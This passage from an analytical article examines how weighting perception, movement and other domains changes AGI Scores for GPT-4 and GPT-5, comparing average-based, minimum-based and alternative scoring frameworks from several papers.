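| Drop visual and auditory processing | 27/80 = 33.8% | 47/80 = 58.8% |
| Also drop working memory for anything but text | 27/72 = 37.5% | 45/72 = 62.5% |
| Merge visual and auditory processing into one domain | 27/90 = 30% | 52/90 = 57.8% |
| Add a motor domain, assuming a score of zero | 27/110 = 24.5% | 57/110 = 51.8% |
| Add all five omitted sensory and motor abilities, assuming zeros | 27/150 = 18% | 57/150 = 38% |

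GPT-5 earned two of the eight working memory points that aren't for text, so dropping those eight changes its score from 47 out of 80 to 45 out of 72. If seeing and hearing are instead merged into one domain, GPT-5 gets the average of its 4 and 6 there, which brings its total from 47 to 52. Merging them is a realistic option, since Burnell and colleagues put all perception into one faculty.

The zeros in the last two rows are assumptions, because Hendrycks and colleagues didn't test either model on these abilities. Zero seems fair for a chatbot with no body, but a tester who connected GPT-5 to a simulated robot might have found some ability. If GPT-5 had earned 3 out of 10 points for movement, its total would be 60/110, or 54.5%.

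The five abilities in the last row are smell, touch, the sense of one's own body, psychomotor ability and psychomotor speed. Hendrycks and colleagues say their speed domain already relates to psychomotor speed to some extent, so the last row partly counts psychomotor speed twice. Without psychomotor speed as a separate ability, the scores would be 19.3% for GPT-4 and 40.7% for GPT-5.

GPT-5 therefore scores anywhere from 38% to 62.5% in this table, without any change in what it can do.

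### Why GPT-4 moves more than GPT-5

Dropping sight and hearing raises GPT-4's score by nearly 7 points and GPT-5's by less than 2. A short formula explains the difference. Suppose a model has an average score of M across n equally weighted domains, so its scores add up to nM. If one drops a domain on which it scored s, the new average is (nM − s) ÷ (n − 1). Subtracting the old average gives the change:

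change = (nM − s)/(n − 1) − M = (M − s)/(n − 1)

The effect of dropping a domain depends on how far the model's score in that domain is from its average. GPT-5 averaged 57% overall and scored 40% on visual processing, so dropping that domain raises its average by (57 − 40) ÷ 9, or about 1.9 points, to 58.9%. Its 60% on auditory processing is slightly above the new average, so dropping hearing as well lowers it by about 0.1 points. GPT-4 averaged 27% and scored zero on both. Dropping vision raises its average by 27 ÷ 9 = 3 points, and dropping hearing as well raises it by another 30 ÷ 8 = 3.75.

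GPT-5's score changed little because GPT-5 was about as good at sight and hearing as it was, on average, at everything else. The small change doesn't mean that these abilities are unimportant.

A 2-point change can determine whether dropping sight and hearing raises or lowers a model's score. GPT-5 missed the 2 points for visual reasoning, which require more than 80% on each of five benchmarks. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of SPACE, one of the five, where people average 88.9%. (Khoja co-authored the definition.) If the model had passed all five, its AGI Score would have been 59%, and dropping sight and hearing would have lowered it slightly, to 58.8%.

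Adding a domain with score s to n equally weighted domains with mean M changes the overall score by (s − M)/(n + 1). A motor domain with a score of zero therefore lowers GPT-5's score by 57 ÷ 11 = 5.2 points and GPT-4's by only 2.5. GPT-5 loses more points, but both models lose one eleventh of their score, so GPT-5 still scores 2.1 times as much as GPT-4. Adding more domains on which both score zero would not change that ratio.

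Dropping sight and hearing narrows GPT-5's lead over GPT-4, leaving its score 1.7 times as high. GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4 in total, and 10 of them came from those two domains. Khoja and Hiscott list image and audio support among GPT-5's main improvements, along with better mathematics and a much larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Someone who thinks perception isn't part of intelligence should therefore conclude that AI made somewhat less progress between 2023 and 2025 than the published scores indicate.

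### Perception in the other eight domains

Deleting the visual and auditory domains still leaves perceptual tasks in the other eight domains. Readers can estimate how many points those tasks are worth from the examples in the definition's appendices.

| Domain | Tasks | Points available | GPT-5's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Remembering sounds, images and videos; matching items across modalities | 8 | 2 |
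| Reasoning | Raven's matrices shown as pictures | 2 | 0 (inferred) |
| Memory storage | Recalling a film; redrawing a diagram | 2 | 0 |
| Memory retrieval | Naming pictured objects; sketching as many designs as possible | 2 | 0 (inferred) |
| Speed | Moving a pointer; visual search, reaction time and inspection time | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **19** | **2** |

The published tables don't list the two inferred zeros separately. Hendrycks and colleagues test Raven's matrices both as pictures and as descriptions, with 2 points for each, and GPT-5 earned 2 of the 4. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models did better than most people on the descriptions but worse than most people on the pictures, a result that earns no points, so GPT-5 presumably got both its points from the descriptions. In memory retrieval, GPT-4 earned 4 of the 6 points for fluency. The version tested couldn't process images,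 so those points must have come from the four verbal tests, such as listing uses for a pencil. GPT-5 also earned 4, probably on the same tests.

The effect on Speed is harder to determine. GPT-5 earned its 3 points there for reading, writing and arithmetic, and scored zero on the other seven tests, not all of which clearly depend on perception. Moving a pointer certainly requires some way of following what is on a screen. Four of the other tests have both visual and text examples, such as finding a bell in a crowded picture or finding every "a" in a paragraph.

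Every example in the remaining two tests is a text task, such as picking the larger of 5.11 and 5.9 or finding the youngest person in a list of birth dates. GPT-5 could read these, so it presumably failed because it took too long. Needless thinking counts against the time limit, and Khoja and Hiscott say that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned at length about simple tasks. Its seven zeros probably reflect both slow perception and overthinking, and the published scores don't separate the two. The table therefore counts only five of the seven tests.

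Adding these 19 points to the 20 for the visual and auditory domains gives 39 points that depend, or may depend, on perception. GPT-5 earned 12 of those 39 points (31%) and 45 of the other 61 (74%). GPT-4 earned none of those 39 points and 27 of the other 61 (44%).

Deleting the two domains named after perception therefore raises GPT-5's score by less than 2 points, while deleting every task that may use perception raises it by nearly 17. The second calculation leaves working memory with only 2 of the 61 points, an oddly small share for a broad ability. But giving all eight domains equal weight again hardly changes GPT-5's result, which becomes 73.4%, and raises GPT-4's to 48.8%.

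The 61 points still include some borderline tasks, such as identifying a celebrity from a photograph, solving a geometry problem with a diagram, or remembering two days later which name went with which voice. Removing these as well would mean splitting abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues scored only as a whole.

By the same count, a text-only model would miss 35 points even if it could take the four mixed speed tests entirely in text, so it couldn't score above 65%. That is only 8 points more than GPT-5 got, and the model would have to be perfect at everything else to reach it.

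### When two models change places

The choice of domains can also change which of two models scores higher. Suppose, for simplicity, that eight of the ten domains use only text and the other two are sight and hearing. A text specialist scores 90% on the eight text domains and zero on the other two, while an all-rounder scores 75% on all ten.

| Treatment of sight and hearing | Text specialist | All-rounder |
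|---|---|---|
| Two domains out of ten | (8 × 90)/10 = 72% | 75% |
| Merged into one domain out of nine | (8 × 90)/9 = 80% | 75% |
| Dropped | 90% | 75% |

The all-rounder scores higher than the specialist if sight and hearing are separate domains. The specialist scores higher if they are dropped or merged into one domain, although the merged version still requires both. The specialist's score is 90% multiplied by the share of the total that doesn't go to perception, so the two models tie when perception has a weight of one sixth. Perception has a weight of 20% as two domains out of ten, and about 11% as one out of nine.

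How a framework groups perceptual abilities can therefore determine which model ranks as closer to AGI. CHC theory treats visual and auditory processing as two broad abilities, which favours the all-rounder. A framework with a single perception faculty would favour the specialist if it weighted all faculties equally.

No set of weights for these ten domains could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 scored at least as high in every domain. Changing the weights can reverse two models' ranking only when each model scores higher in at least one domain, which is more likely when companies release competing models at about the same time.

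### When one domain decides the verdict

If a model's score is the average across ten domains, adding an eleventh can lower it by at most one eleventh. But adding a domain can turn a pass into a fail if the model must reach some minimum in every domain.

Burnell and colleagues compare systems with the median person on each of ten faculties. If a system beat 90% of people on all ten, adding an eleventh on which it beat only 40% would lower its average from 90 to (10 × 90 + 40) ÷ 11, or about 85. That average is still excellent, but the system would no longer match the median person on every faculty.

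This makes the decision about movement much more important. Burnell and colleagues put motor control inside a broader faculty, where strong writing and speech could make up for weak motor control if the evaluator averaged the scores. If they had made motor control a separate faculty, a system that excelled at everything else but had clumsy hands would fail. Their published profiles are all of hypothetical systems, so nobody can yet check how a real one would score.

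A rule like this is also harder to pass than "the human median" suggests, because few people are above the median at everything. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would be (one half multiplied by itself ten times). But human abilities correlate. If every pair correlated at .5, which is within the range for the parts of the Wechsler scales, and scores followed a bell curve, the proportion would be 1 in 11. Adding any other faculty would lower it further. That doesn't make the rule wrong, since an AGI is meant to have the range of people in general, but a system that passed would be considerably more well-rounded than a typical person.

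The AGI Score is an average across domains, so a model's strengths in some can make up for weaknesses in others. But Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100% for AGI, which a model can reach only with full marks in every domain.

Khoja's forecast uses a slightly lower threshold, an AGI Score above 95%. He gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model that passes it by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model that was perfect on the other eight domains would need to average more than 75% on sight and hearing to pass. If movement were added as an eleventh, equally weighted domain, a model that scored zero on it couldn't pass, because its maximum would be 10 ÷ 11, or 90.9%. Even a model with full marks in the other ten domains would need more than 45% for movement, so Khoja would have to forecast progress in robotics too.

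### Between an average and a minimum

Fourati proposes a compromise between an average and a minimum. It uses a family of averages in which a number, p, controls how much weak domains count:

score = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. When p is 0, it is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. As p falls, strong domains make up less for weak ones, and when p is extremely negative, the score is that of the weakest domain. Fourati averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

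On measures stricter than an ordinary average, GPT-5's zero for memory storage affects its score far more than anything else, including its weak vision. Under a pure minimum rule, GPT-5 scores zero with or without sight and hearing. Dropping sight and hearing lowers its geometric mean from about 15% to 11%, because the zero is then one of eight scores instead of one of ten. Raising memory storage from zero to 30% would lift the geometric mean to 54% but add only 3 points to the ordinary average.

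The geometric means also depend on what number replaces a zero score. A single true zero would make the whole mean zero, so Fourati substitutes a tiny positive number. The figures of 15% and 11% come from counting a zero as one millionth of full marks. Counting it as one hundredth would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 15% to 39%. Until a model has some long-term memory, a strict measure provides very little evidence about whether perception should count.

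### From half the weight to none

Equal weights for ten domains give sight and hearing a combined 20% and movement almost nothing. Two papers from 2026 make very different choices.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, give sensory and motor abilities half the weight. They start from CHC theory and mark each ability as covered (1), partly covered (0.5) or not covered (0). Four abilities count as cognitive: quantitative knowledge, reasoning, visual processing, and language. The rest of the score comes from a single sensory and motor category:

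generality = 0.5 × (average of the four cognitive abilities) + 0.5 × (sensory and motor score)

A system with all four cognitive abilities but no sensory or motor ability would score 0.5, or 0.8 if all five categories had equal weight. A text-only model that also lacked visual processing would score 0.375, or 0.6 with equal weights.

Da Pelo and colleagues justify the large weight by citing evidence that the body is central to human cognition. That is reasonable for judging how plausible an AI is as a model of the human mind, which is their purpose. It's a much weaker reason for giving the body half the weight in a definition of AGI, since a system could match people's abilities without working as people do. Their categories also overlap, because visual processing appears both as a cognitive ability and as part of the sensory and motor category. The scoring is also coarse, since partial coverage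 of the sensory and motor category adds 0.25, as much as full coverage of two cognitive abilities.

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, give vision and hearing no weight. They model how relying on AI might change human thinking, so they need to put people and AI on a common scale. Their model has only two cognitive dimensions, fluid reasoning and crystallised knowledge. They assign eight of Hendrycks's ten domains to these two and leave out vision and hearing. Reasoning, working memory and speed go into the fluid dimension, and knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and both kinds of long-term memory go into the crystallised one.

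CHC theory doesn't explain why Jolakoski and colleagues leave out only the senses. Their reason is that the theory treats visual and auditory processing as broad abilities in their own right. But they acknowledge that it treats working memory, speed, mathematics, and reading and writing the same way, and they still assign those to one dimension or the other.

From GPT-5's scores, they calculate:

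- fluid: (7 + 4 + 3)/30 = 46.7%
- crystallised: (9 + 10 + 10 + 0 + 4)/50 = 66.0%

They combine the two figures into a score of 51.9 for GPT-5, compared with 95.7 for their human baseline. The ratio is 0.543, so GPT-5 scores a little over half the baseline on this scale. They say this isn't a validated comparison of human and machine intelligence. The units also differ, since the human figures are on an IQ-style scale where 100 is the average, while the AI figures are percentages of full marks.

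They also tested putting vision and hearing back in. The ratio becomes 0.550 if both go into the fluid dimension and 0.516 if both go into the crystallised one. These changes are small for the same reason that GPT-5's AGI Score barely moved. GPT-5 averaged 50% on the two senses, which isn't far from its average on either dimension. Dropping both kinds of long-term memory instead raises the ratio to 0.719.

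However, perception has a substantial effect even on this result. Jolakoski and colleagues removed only the two domains named after the senses, and other domains also contain perceptual tasks. GPT-5 got full marks for text in working memory, but images and sound brought its score down to 4 out of 10. Counting only text would raise that score to 10 out of 10, the fluid figure to (7 + 10 + 3)/30 = 66.7%, and the ratio to 0.658.

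### What about the models of 2026?

Nobody appears to have published an AGI Score for a 2026 model. In August 2026, the definition's official website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every dimension. He gave no new score. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so its 57% is far out of date as a measure of what AI can do, although Jolakoski and colleagues call its results "frontier-model scores".

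Converting results from a handful of separate benchmarks into the ten domain scores that make up an AGI Score would mostly be guesswork. Models have improved enormously at mathematics and considerably at children's picture puzzles, but an AGI Score also requires tests of memory across sessions, rhythm, reaction time and many other abilities.

GPT-5's results are a poor guide to how much these choices matter now. If a newer model scored 95% on the eight other domains and 70% on both sight and hearing, its AGI Score under the formula would be 90%. Dropping the two senses would raise it by 5 points, about three times the change for GPT-5, and adding a motor domain at zero would lower it by 8 points, to 82%. As models approach full marks elsewhere, including an ability on which they lag lowers the total by more.
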